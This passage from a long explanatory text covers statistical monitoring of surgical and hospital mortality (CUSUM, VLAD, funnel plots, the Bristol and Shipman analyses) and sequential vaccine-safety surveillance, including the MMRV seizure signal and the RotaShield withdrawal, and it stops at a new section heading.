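Both crossings could have happened by chance. A stretch of operations that averages 16 deaths will have 27 or more about once in 130 times, and the 277 deaths would fill about 17 separate stretches of that length. The chart also tested a new, overlapping stretch after every operation. Poloniecki and colleagues did not adjust for this repeated testing and acknowledged that their limits have no defined false-alarm rate. After risk adjustment, they found no significant difference in mortality between calendar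 years. Steiner and colleagues add that new operations are continually added to the comparison group, which can hide a slow worsening in results.

The VLAD's other weakness is that it stores up credit. A surgeon with 200 good results starts a bad spell with the line far above any lower limit, and many patients may die before it gets there. The CUSUM's floor at zero prevents this. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, answered O'Neill and colleagues by running 10,000 simulated CUSUMs through four scenarios that O'Neill's team had used for the VLAD. These are some of the results:

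| Scenario | Patient at which they checked | VLADs beyond the limit | CUSUMs beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate of 5%, as expected | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| Death rate of 2% from the start, 1% expected | 25 | 8% | 1% |
| Death rate of 2% from the start, 1% expected | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| Death rate of 10%, as expected, but six deaths in a row just before patient 100 | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| Death rate rises from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

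The VLAD did better only in the first few dozen patients, when the death rate was wrong from the start and no credit had built up. The comparison is a little artificial because every simulated patient had the same risk. It also shows that any chart can do little to detect a small change within a hundred patients. Even a CUSUM tuned to the rise from 10% to 12.5% would have been beyond its limit in only 15% of cases by patient 200.

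Steiner and colleagues' comparison at the heart centre supports this. They built a CUSUM from observed minus expected deaths and gave it the same false-alarm rate as their own chart. The CUSUM took 485 operations to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 215 for their chart. Without a reference value above the expected risk, the sum rises by chance more often, so it needs a higher limit.

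Steiner and Woodall propose showing surgeons the VLAD while a CUSUM runs in the background to produce the alarms. Cordier, Prieur and Duclos, in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combined the two in one chart and tried it on the records of 45 surgeons in Lyon. The line shows observed minus expected complications, and colour marks the stretches where a CUSUM signalled. In their worked example, one digestive surgeon's 145 procedures produced five signals, three of improvement and two of deterioration, although the final total was only 2.5 complications below expectation. Such frequent reversals seem more likely to come from limits set too tight than from five real changes in the surgeon's performance within 14 months.

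### Would a chart have caught Bristol and Shipman?

The statisticians who went back to the two scandals used an older relative of the CUSUM, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in a book of 1947. It adds up the same log-likelihood scores but has no floor at zero. Instead it has two boundaries:

- at log[(1 − β)/α], the test stops and concludes that the risk is raised
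- at log[β/(1 − α)], it stops and concludes that the risk is as predicted

Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real rise. With both at 1%, the boundaries are +4.6 and −4.6. The upper boundary limits false alarms because any record that reaches it is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable under the raised risk as under the predicted risk. The raised risk produces such records with probability 1 − β, so the predicted risk produces them with probability at most α, however often anyone checks. Wald's test stops when the record reaches either boundary, but a hospital has to keep monitoring. A CUSUM is in effect a series of Wald tests with the lower boundary at zero, each starting when the last one ends without an alarm.

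In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied the test to old records of three groups: babies under one who had heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995, Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997, and the adult patients of a team of heart surgeons in London. The London surgeons showed no significant departure from expected performance. For Bristol, the test could have given an alarm after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national collection of surgical results.

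The register probably mattered because the test needs an expected death rate as well as a count of deaths. A surgeon's own log supplies only the count. The Bristol Inquiry found that the hospital's clinicians had both at the time, in their own logs and computer systems and in the register's reports.

The evidence against Bristol came from several sources. *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data* describes them as inconsistent and of mediocre quality, but they agreed reasonably well and pointed to excess deaths in open-heart operations on children under one. David Spiegelhalter, who led the inquiry's statisticians, later said there was "clear water" between Bristol and the 11 other centres, as The Independent reported. According to the statisticians' reply to the Bristol Inquiry, even a submission that challenged their analysis accepted that there were excess deaths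 in two types of operation between 1991 and 1995.

For Shipman, the 2003 tests gave an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the group used for comparison. The difference is enormous, since by 1997 he had only about a year left in practice. An invented example shows how it can arise. For yearly counts, the score for a doubled death rate is

(observed deaths × log 2) − expected deaths.

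Suppose that 28 of a doctor's elderly patients die every year. If the expected number is 20, based on national figures, the yearly score is 19.4 − 20, or −0.6, and an alarm is unlikely. If the expected number for the same doctor and patients is 16, based on neighbouring practices, the score is +3.4 and the sum passes 4.6 in the second year.

The count of deaths can also vary with the source. Certificates signed by the doctor leave out deaths that a colleague certified. The practice's full patient list includes patients the doctor hardly saw, whose deaths dilute any excess. Spiegelhalter explained in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that the expected numbers in an observed-minus-expected plot for Shipman came from death rates in the community. Such rates can allow for age and sex but not for how frail a doctor's own patients are.

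Spiegelhalter says in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* that Shipman could have stood out as unusual after only about 40 deaths if someone had collected the data and analysed them properly. Nobody was doing so. Shipman's records alone cannot show how many innocent colleagues would also have stood out.

### Watching every doctor and hospital at once

In a pilot study for the Shipman Inquiry that used only rudimentary risk adjustment, many family doctors appeared to have raised death rates. Follow-up traced this to blameless causes, such as looking after elderly people in care homes. Better adjustment would remove some of these signals, but chance would still produce many. If a regulator monitored 10,000 doctors with charts that each gave one false alarm every 50 years on average, it would have to investigate about 200 innocent doctors a year.

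For a one-off comparison of many hospitals, statisticians often use a funnel plot. Each hospital is a point, with its size on the horizontal axis and its result on the vertical one. The limits lie at

target ± k × s,

where s is the standard error for a hospital of that size and k is usually 2 or 3. Small hospitals vary more by chance, so the limits are wide on the left and narrow towards the right. The plot discourages people from reading meaning into a league table, where the smallest hospitals tend to occupy both the top and the bottom.

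Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted a year's change in rates of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, at 168 English NHS trusts, which run hospitals. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, where chance alone would put about eight. A regulator who investigated all sixteen could expect roughly half to be false alarms. Three of them were outside the 99.8% limits, where chance alone would put fewer than one.

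The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the units that signal. With thousands of tests, it is a better target than the chance of any false alarm, which only extreme limits could keep low. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 indicators at a threshold of p = 0.002. About two will signal by chance. If 20 signal, the false discovery rate is around 10%, but if only three signal, most of them are probably false. The American company HealthGrades ignored this in its hospital ratings. It gave one star to hospitals that fell below a central 90% range. About 5% would fall below it by chance, and between 10% and 15% received one star. If its five-star hospitals are assessed the same way, between a third and a half of all the hospitals it singled out were probably false positives.

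These calculations assume that hospitals would differ only by chance if all were performing equally well. In practice overdispersion usually makes them differ by more. Poor risk adjustment can cause it, as can differences in local policy, and very large counts make trivial differences statistically significant. Hospitals may also really vary in the quality of their care. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe two ways to widen the limits:

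- multiplicative: target ± k × s × √φ, which stretches every hospital's limits by the same factor
- additive: target ± k × √(s² + τ²), which assumes that hospitals' true levels vary around the target with standard deviation τ

They estimate φ as the average squared distance from the target, measured in standard errors. They first set the lowest 10% of values to the 10th percentile and the highest 10% to the 90th, so that the outliers they are looking for do not widen the limits and go undetected.

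The choice between the two affects which hospitals stand out. For deaths after emergency admission at 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006, the multiplicative method doubled the width of the limits, while the additive method gave a τ of 0.05 on the square-root scale used for the analysis. From those figures, the upper 99.8% limits for the ratio of observed to expected deaths are:

| Expected deaths | No adjustment | Multiplicative | Additive |
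|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| 600 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.36 |

The additive limits are tighter than the multiplicative ones for trusts with fewer than 300 expected deaths and looser for larger trusts. Mid Staffordshire, which later became notorious for poor care, was outside the additive limits but inside the multiplicative ones. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer the additive method because it usually fits the data better. In many funnel plots the scatter stops narrowing among the largest hospitals, which suggests lasting differences between them that more data would not average out.

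Both adjustments treat the existing spread as normal. If many hospitals are giving poor care, the regulator will widen the limits to include them, much as wider limits would have hidden the coil factory's faults. Large overdispersion is a reason to look for its cause before accepting wide limits.

### What England's mortality alerts found

In 2007 England's Healthcare Commission began to monitor hospital deaths continuously, and its successor, the Care Quality Commission, continued the work. With about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 trusts, the system could scan close to 200,000 CUSUMs at once. Its designers wanted at most 10% of signals to be false. The formal procedure gave thresholds that changed with the data, which made them hard to explain to the public. They were generally near p = 0.001, so the regulator fixed the threshold there. Even then, about 200 of 200,000 stable series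 would be above the threshold at any moment. The regulator combined some rare conditions into larger groups, and the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

Staff first checked whether coding practices or an unusual mix of patients could explain an alert. There were 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, including some from a separate system at Imperial College London, and staff took up 42 of them with the trust concerned. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts the regulator handled led to an improvement plan. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that most alerts did not recur once a trust had had time to make changes.

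These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. A hospital questioned by its regulator has good reason to write an improvement plan, whether or not its care was poor. Death rates also tend to fall after an alert even if nothing changes, because part of the excess was usually luck. And the number of alerts doesn't show how many failing hospitals never triggered one.

The regulator had a better check on its annual screening, which used other data to choose hospitals for inspection. It inspected the trusts that looked riskiest and a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors overturned 26% of the high-risk group's claims to have met a standard, compared with 13% in the random group. The screening was therefore informative, but the random inspections found failures it had missed, and the regulator used those inspections to improve the next round of screening.

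### If the risk model is wrong, old or open to gaming

Any risk model omits some risks. The Parsonnet score ignores lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries, so a surgeon who takes many patients with these problems will look worse than they are. Steiner and colleagues accept this, and treat a signal as a reason for an independent clinician to examine the deaths that caused it. If the same omitted factor keeps explaining signals, it should be added to the model. It also helps to compare a surgeon with their own past results, as Poloniecki's team did with a hospital, because an omission that affects old and new patients equally cancels out. This doesn't help if the surgeon's new patients are sicker in ways the model doesn't measure.

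An outdated model is more dangerous because its errors tend to hide bad results rather than cause false alarms. As surgery improves, a model from an earlier period predicts too many deaths. Parsonnet published his score in New Jersey in 1989, and within a few years it was overpredicting deaths at St George's by about a third. If St George's had fed the raw score into a CUSUM tuned to a doubling of the odds of death, the reference value, above which a death rate makes the sum tend to rise, would have been 13.0% for a patient of average predicted risk (9.4%). The hospital's true death rate was 7.0%, and doubling the odds would have raised it to that same 13.0%. The sum would therefore have had no tendency to rise, and any alarm would have been due to chance.

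The remedy is to refit the model, and a second chart designed to detect improvement can show when this is due. But if results have slowly worsened, refitting would build the extra deaths into the predictions. It would be sensible to refit only after someone has explained the change, and to keep the old predictions for comparison.

Surgeons also help produce the data used to judge them. If the score included coronary difficulty, which is partly a matter of opinion, a surgeon could rate patients as riskier than they are and always seem to beat the prediction. Steiner and colleagues point out that a surgeon could do this knowingly or unwittingly. A surgeon who scored every patient with a 2% risk of death as 4% could have twice the death rate they should and still match the model. The main defence is to leave such judgements out of the score and let the independent clinician consider them after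 a signal. This makes the predictions less accurate but gives the surgeon fewer ways to influence them.

### Hindsight

Everyone knew what had happened at Bristol and in Shipman's practice before analysts ran the tests, and no risk model can correct for that. The analysts could choose the patients, the comparison group and the boundaries, and the two alarm dates for Shipman show how much these choices matter. A rise in deaths also looks more obvious once people know its cause. In 2015 deaths rose at the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital, and a court later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse there, of murdering babies. Yet Spiegelhalter told a public inquiry that the rise was "not extreme enough" to prompt an external investigation, according to BBC News' *Letby unit baby death rise 'not extreme'*.

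This objection can be partly answered. The boundaries of Wald's test follow from the chosen error rates, which limits how far they can be adjusted, and the London surgeons passed the same test that Bristol failed. Bristol also stood out in several sources of data. The case is weaker for Shipman, because the pilot study found so many innocent doctors with similar signals. The deaths did show up in his figures, but whether a regulator would have singled him out in 1985 depends on how it would have dealt with those other doctors.

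Mid Staffordshire is a fairer test, because the charts were running at the time. Both the regulator's system and Imperial College's had been raising alerts about the trust since mid-2007, for several kinds of patient. The trust repeatedly blamed coding errors. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality, particularly among emergency admissions, and many organisational failures.

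## Weekly safety checks on new vaccines

Vaccine trials are usually too small to detect rare harms, so safety teams keep counting harms after a vaccine goes on sale. In late 1998 American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. More than 500,000 infants had received it by 1999, when the manufacturer withdrew it because it could cause intussusception, a serious bowel obstruction. The first warning came from voluntary reports, which don't show how many people were vaccinated.

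The Vaccine Safety Datalink supplies that number. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in 1990 with four health plans, and it now links the vaccination and diagnosis records of more than nine million people. Since 2005 its staff have checked the safety of new vaccines every week, which they call rapid cycle analysis. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that the plans send only a few variables each week, mainly counts of people vaccinated and of those later given a particular diagnosis.

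The team names the diagnoses in advance. In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (2007), Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues chose outcomes that were serious, clearly defined, biologically plausible and already suspected from earlier reports. Seizures are clearly defined, for example, but dizziness is too vague and had tended to produce false signals. They also applied the weekly system to past RotaShield records. It would have signalled in May 1999, after 16 weeks, about when the voluntary reports began to attract attention.

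### The febrile seizure signal

The combined measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) vaccine, or MMRV, replaces two injections with one. American regulators licensed it in 2005, and in 2006 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC, said it preferred MMRV to separate injections. Trials had shown that MMRV caused more fevers. Fever in young children can trigger febrile seizures, which are frightening but usually harmless. Nobody knew whether MMRV also caused more of these seizures.

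From 2007 the Datalink team checked six outcomes every week in vaccinated children aged 12 to 23 months. They compared seizures in the 42 days after MMRV with the number expected from children who had received the older vaccines between 2000 and 2006. After about 43,000 doses they had a signal, with roughly twice as many febrile seizures 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after separate injections. They told the committee in February 2008, and it dropped its preference for MMRV.

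The team went on counting until October 2008. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (2010) compares 83,107 children who had MMRV with 376,354 who had the separate injections on the same day. Three analyses of days 7 to 10 gave similar answers:

| Analysis | Risk or odds after MMRV, relative to separate injections | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
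| All recorded seizures | 1.98 | 1.43 to 2.73 |
| Febrile seizures confirmed from medical charts | 2.17 | 1.61 to 2.93 |
| Each child compared with their own later days | 1.92 | 1.39 to 2.66 |

MMRV caused 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses. At that rate, the first 43,000 doses would have caused about 18. The CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose unless the family preferred MMRV.

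The follow-up was not fully independent, because about half of its MMRV doses had produced the original signal. Early estimates also tend to be too high, since a test is most likely to signal when chance has raised the count. But the estimate stayed near two as the number of doses doubled, and a separate study by Jacobsen and colleagues also found more febrile seizures 5 to 12 days after MMRV vaccination.

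When each child served as their own comparison, the relative odds were 1.92 for days 7 to 10 but 1.3 for the full 42 days, because the other days diluted the effect. The team found the cluster with a scan statistic, which tests every window of 1 to 21 days and corrects for the number of windows tested.

### Why a weekly test needs its own boundary

Each weekly test uses all the data collected so far, so it shares most of its data with the previous one. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows more slowly than when an inspector tests a fresh batch every day. With an ordinary two-sided 5% test repeated at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm still reaches 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50.

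The remedy is to raise the boundary so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole surveillance period is 5%. Designers can cap the total risk of a false alarm because surveillance of a new vaccine has a planned end, unlike a factory's CUSUM.

Wald's sequential test, which statisticians applied to Bristol and Shipman, also limits the chance of a false alarm over repeated checks. The Datalink team tried it first, but the user must choose a specific increase in risk to test for. Davis recalls testing one new vaccine for a 20% increase and for a doubling, and getting opposite answers. Suppose that the true risk is 20% above normal, and that 360 events occur when 300 were expected. The test for a 20% increase has a score of 360 × ln 1.2 − 60, or +5.6, which is above a boundary of +4.6 and so signals an increased risk. The test for a doubling has a score of 360 × ln 2 − 300, or about −50,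 so it would have ended long before, with the vaccine judged safe.

### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the team, solved this by letting the data choose the increase. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out the version for counts. Suppose that c events have occurred when m were expected. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and the vaccine multiplies the risk by r, the probability of seeing c events is

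e^(−rm) (rm)^c / c!

Dividing this by the same expression with r = 1 gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is

c ln r − (r − 1)m.

The slope of this with respect to r is c/r − m, which is zero when r = c/m. The best-fitting increase is therefore simply observed over expected. Putting it back into the formula gives the test statistic:

m − c + c ln(c/m).

If c is no greater than m, the statistic is zero, because the test looks only for increases. Here are its values when three events were expected:

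| Events observed | Statistic | Chance of at least this many if the risk is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 3.89 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5.04 | 0.1% |

The published critical value is 3.63 if surveillance is due to end once 20 events are expected. Eight events therefore give no signal, although they would be significant in a one-off test. Ten events would easily give a signal, but a ninth event by then would already have set off the alarm.

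Testing the data once, with a one-sided 5% test, would require a statistic of about 1.35. With continuous monitoring, the critical value is 3.30 if surveillance ends at 5 expected events, 3.95 at 100 and 4.32 at 1,000. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much higher critical value than a single test, but extending the surveillance raises it only a little further. The statistic can cross the critical value only when an event occurs, so a computer can calculate the total chance of a false alarm exactly and adjust the critical value until that chance is 5%.

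With a limit of 20 expected events, the test detects a doubled risk 92% of the time. On average, it does so when about seven events were expected and about 14 have occurred. It detects a 50% increase in risk only 45% of the time, but raising the limit to 100 expected events brings that to 98%. Kulldorff and Silva argue that longer surveillance costs little once the system is running, whereas slow detection exposes everyone vaccinated in the meantime to the risk, and most of those people are outside the monitored health plans.

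The basic test can also signal on a single event, if it occurs while the expected count is still below about 0.01. Requiring at least three events avoids this and lowers the critical value from 3.63 to 3.29. For a doubled risk, the requirement raises the detection rate from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average wait for a signal. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six events.

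The test is good at detecting a harm that is present from the first dose. It is much weaker at detecting a later rise in risk, because good early results can offset later bad ones, as they do in the surgeons' VLAD. Suppose surveillance will end at 50 expected events, with a critical value of 3.82. At first, 20 events are expected and 20 occur. Then a faulty batch doubles the risk, and 20 more occur when only 10 are expected. The statistic for all 40 events is only 1.5, although the last 20 alone would have scored 3.86, enough to trigger a signal.

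The absence of a signal can also be weak evidence of safety. The Datalink was already monitoring a new meningococcal vaccine when voluntary reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, began arriving. Lieu and colleagues found no cases among vaccinated people after about 120,000 doses, and Davis writes that such results reassured federal agencies. But at the team's background rate, only about 0.2 cases were expected in the 42 days after vaccination. Even if the vaccine had raised the risk tenfold, the chance of seeing none was about one in seven.

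### Spending the error over time

An analyst can divide up the 5% with a single boundary for the whole period or with a spending function, which fixes in advance how much of it the test may have used by each stage. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* (2025) describes spending functions based on the share of the planned information that has arrived. With an even schedule, the test could use 1.25% by the time a quarter of the expected events had accrued, and 2.5% by halfway. Because the schedule follows events rather than dates, missing a week doesn't break it.

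The choice of schedule depends on when a false alarm would do the most harm. Using more of the allowed false-alarm probability at the start can catch a severe reaction sooner, but it leaves less for the later stages, when there is enough data to detect a modest one. All such schedules need a planned end. Some monitors of prediction models instead use tests based on e-values, which don't need one.

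### Historical rates or the same people

The test accounts only for chance, so if the expected number is wrong, it may signal even though the vaccine is harmless. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the choice of boundary. Vaccine-safety teams mainly use two baselines.

The historical baseline is the rate of the outcome in the same number of days after earlier vaccinations. The self-controlled risk interval design follows the same vaccinated people through both a risk interval, when the vaccine might cause harm, and a control interval, when it should not, and compares the two. *Accessing the Freshest Feasible Data for Conducting Active Influenza Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Yih, Zichittella and colleagues, 2015) describes a pilot scheme for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that used both methods to look for seizures after flu vaccination. For the injected vaccine,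 the risk interval was the day of vaccination and the next day, and the control interval was days 14 to 20.

| | Historical rates | Self-controlled risk interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biases it removes | Differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't, if the historical rates come from vaccinated people | Differences between people that stay fixed, such as sex and chronic illness |
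| Biases it leaves | Changes over the years in patients, vaccines or the way doctors record diagnoses | Differences between the two intervals, such as age, season or vaccination on days when a child is well |
| Speed | Faster | Slower |

Relying on historical rates can reverse the result of a safety comparison. Davis reports that in early tests of the system, the older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its acellular replacement, although trials had shown the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures, so the rate seemed to rise just as the safer vaccine arrived. The expected result appeared only after the team adjusted for the trend.

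A self-controlled comparison largely avoids this problem because the intervals are only weeks apart, but it has less statistical power. A historical comparison takes its expected number from years of data, while a self-controlled one has to estimate it from a few control cases. Nine seizures against a historical expectation of 2.96 give a statistic of 3.98. If seizures occurred at that same expected rate in the control period, with about ten over its seven days, the self-controlled statistic would be only about 2.8.

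Another way to deal with bias is to measure it. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines the maximized test with empirical calibration, which estimates a method's usual error by applying the method to outcomes the vaccine is known not to cause.

### Records that arrive late

Doctors and insurers take weeks to process a claim, so the latest count of events is always too low. Unless the analyst lowers the expected number as well, a real harm can look like normal variation. Yih and colleagues give an example from their pilot:

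- There are 3.3 expected cases in a recent group of vaccinated people.
- Emergency departments normally see 75% of cases, and 60% of their records arrive within two weeks.
- Hospital wards see the other 25%, and 5% of their records arrive within two weeks.

The adjusted expectation is 3.3 × (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.05), or 1.5 cases. If the vaccine had doubled the risk, about three cases would have shown up by then, which would not look like an excess compared with the unadjusted figure of 3.3.

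In a self-controlled comparison, late data cause the opposite error and make the vaccine look more dangerous than it is. This happens because the control interval comes after the risk interval, so its records are less complete at any given time. The pilot therefore waited until the data for both intervals were more than 85% complete, which took 7 to 13 weeks for emergency departments and 10 to 18 weeks for hospital wards. The first self-controlled test was not possible until March 2014, although Americans get most of their flu vaccinations in October and November.

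Records can also change after the analyst has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) shows that events missed at one look can be added to the count at the next without raising the false-alarm rate. Events that later turn out to be mistakes are a bigger problem, because they made the earlier test more prone to false alarms than planned, and later boundaries have to allow for that. For example, if the boundary at an earlier look was nine events and one of the recorded events was not real, eight real ones would have been enough to signal.

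### A signal that the second baseline did not show

The flu pilot also produced a signal in March 2014, for seizures in children aged 6 to 23 months who received the flu vaccine together with PCV13, a pneumococcal vaccine. There were nine seizures against 2.96 expected, and the test statistic was 3.98, above the critical value of 2.87. By the last analysis in May there were 12 seizures, 2.7 times the 4.47 expected.

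The self-controlled test, which the team had chosen in advance as the main test, never signalled. At the end, the data included four seizures in the two risk days and ten in the seven control days. The relative risk per day was 1.4, and the test statistic was 0.15.

The historical baseline matched these children imperfectly because it came from children who had the flu vaccine with or without other vaccines, while the pilot split its own children by whether they also had PCV13. Those without PCV13 had eight seizures, compared with 13.9 expected. The two groups together had 20, compared with 18.4 expected, so there was almost no overall excess after flu vaccination. The difference between the groups could come from PCV13, from giving the two vaccines together, or from other differences between the children.

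The self-controlled estimate doesn't prove that the alarm was false, though. It rests on only 14 cases, and its 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.9 includes the threefold risk suggested by the historical comparison. A further analysis found higher odds of seizure in children who had both vaccines than in those who had the flu vaccine without PCV13, but it could not separate the effect of PCV13 from that of the combination. The FDA paid for a larger self-controlled study to separate the two.

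### From signal to confirmed risk

A signal therefore starts an investigation. Nieminen (2017), in *Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs*, describes three stages: identifying an unexpected harm, refining the suspicion by testing a specific vaccine and outcome, and confirming it with a one-off, more detailed study. Weekly tests belong to the second stage, because someone has already named the outcome. The Datalink and FDA teams then follow roughly the same order:

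1. Check the data and the background rates for errors and trends.
2. See whether the events cluster in a biologically plausible period after vaccination.
3. Repeat the comparison with another baseline and adjust for factors such as age, season and health plan.
4. Read the medical charts to confirm the diagnoses.
5. Estimate the risk in a larger study.

The early checks take little work and remove many signals before anyone has to read hundreds of charts. For MMRV, reviewers who did not know which vaccine each child had received read 451 charts and confirmed 87% of the cases as febrile seizures. The confirmation rate was similar for both vaccine groups, so miscoding could not explain the difference in seizures between them.

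These steps rule out most signals. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes. Nine of the ten signals were spurious, and the other led to a change in national policy. With 25 to 35 vaccine-outcome pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, chance alone would produce fewer than two false signals on average. Some pairs may have been tested more than once, but most of the nine probably came from problems that no sequential boundary can fix. Yih and colleagues list imprecise background rates, changes in coding, unsuitable comparison groups and miscoded diagnoses among the causes.

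Policymakers do not always wait for the last step. The advisory committee dropped its preference for MMRV on preliminary evidence. This was a reasonable precaution because doctors could go back to the separate injections. In the flu pilot, the team had decided beforehand not to review charts if a seizure signal appeared for the injected vaccine. Such a signal would not have been surprising, at least one other national system was monitoring the same outcome, and an earlier evaluation had not found the risk large enough to change vaccination recommendations.

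Weekly tests also cannot replace voluntary reports. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) describes how individual case reports from Israel and the United States first pointed to heart inflammation in young men after mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Comparisons of observed with expected cases came later, as did planned rapid cycle analyses.

Researchers now use the method well beyond the Datalink. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) applies the maximized test monthly against background rates and adds further analyses whenever a signal appears. One study of a respiratory syncytial virus vaccine given during pregnancy starts with rapid cycle analysis, then moves to a larger cohort study, because early samples are too small to adjust for many differences between women.

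In September 2025 the advisory committee, whose members the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed, reconsidered MMRV and recommended against it for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In March 2026 a federal court suspended the votes of Kennedy's appointees, according to a statement from the plaintiffs (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments*). The right policy depends on how much a family values one injection over two, as well as on the estimate of one extra seizure per 2,300 doses.

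## Adverse-event reports with no count of people exposed

The Vaccine Safety Datalink can test a vaccine every week because its health plans record who received it. Most drug-safety databases have no such record. They rely on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in reactions that they suspect a product caused. The number of reports is roughly

people exposed × risk of the reaction × chance that someone reports it,

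and often nobody knows any of the three. Twenty reports could come from a harmless drug that millions take, or from a dangerous one that few doctors have thought to suspect. Regulators keep these databases because they cover whole countries and can contain reactions that nobody was looking for.

### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

American doctors report suspected vaccine reactions to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run together. The FDA licensed the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield on 31 August 1998 after trials in which 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 controls. Chance could explain the difference, but the label mentioned it and asked doctors to report cases. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* and CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* give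 the sequence that followed:

| Date in 1999 | Reports so far | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 10 | The CDC starts two larger studies |
| 17 June | | The CDC alerts its advisory committee |
| 6 July | 15 | |
| 16 July | | The CDC recommends postponing vaccination |
| October | | The manufacturer withdraws the vaccine, and on the 22nd the committee withdraws its recommendation |
| 31 December | 112 | |

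The count alone did not justify the July decision. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated how many cases would have occurred by coincidence. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted 51 of every 100,000 infants for intussusception each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. The weeks following those doses total about 29,000 infant-years, in which 14 to 16 infants would be expected to fall ill even without the vaccine. Among infants vaccinated by then, VAERS held 11 cases that began within a week of a dose.

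The timing was more suspicious. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill within a week of a dose. Doctors are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, so we would expect some clustering. But that tendency would not explain why 11 infants fell ill on days three to five and none in the first two days.

The CDC also had early data from two places where it could compare cases with doses. At a Californian health plan that recorded its vaccinations, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this was based on one case, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's rate for the same week was similar, but it was based on three cases and on the assumption that doctors had given 85% of the doses distributed there. None of the three sources was conclusive, but they agreed, and waiting would do little harm because the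 rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. Infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose in one study, and 30 times as likely in the other. The vaccine caused about one case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched the cases in those studies with the cases in VAERS to estimate how many VAERS had missed. If the two lists are independent, the share of the studies' cases that also appear in VAERS estimates the share of all cases reported to VAERS. That estimate was 47%.

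### Comparing shares instead of rates

VAERS collected ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield in the vaccine's first months, compared with only four after other vaccines in the previous eight years. This comparison needed no count of doses. Disproportionality analysis does the same thing routinely. The analyst compares the share of a product's reports that mention an event with the share for all other products.

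In this invented database, 25 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention the event:

| | Event | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 25 | b = 975 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 98,500 | 99,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the two simplest measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the two shares:

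PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 2.5% / 0.505% = 4.95.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = 5.05.

They nearly agree because the event is a small part of both rows.

Some of the unknowns cancel out of the ROR. If ten times as many people took the drug, both a and b would grow tenfold and the ROR would stay the same. It would also stay the same if this drug's users reported every kind of event more often, or if doctors reported this event more often for every drug. Differences in patients' underlying health do not cancel, and neither does a tendency to report this event more often with this drug in particular.

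### Shrinking small counts

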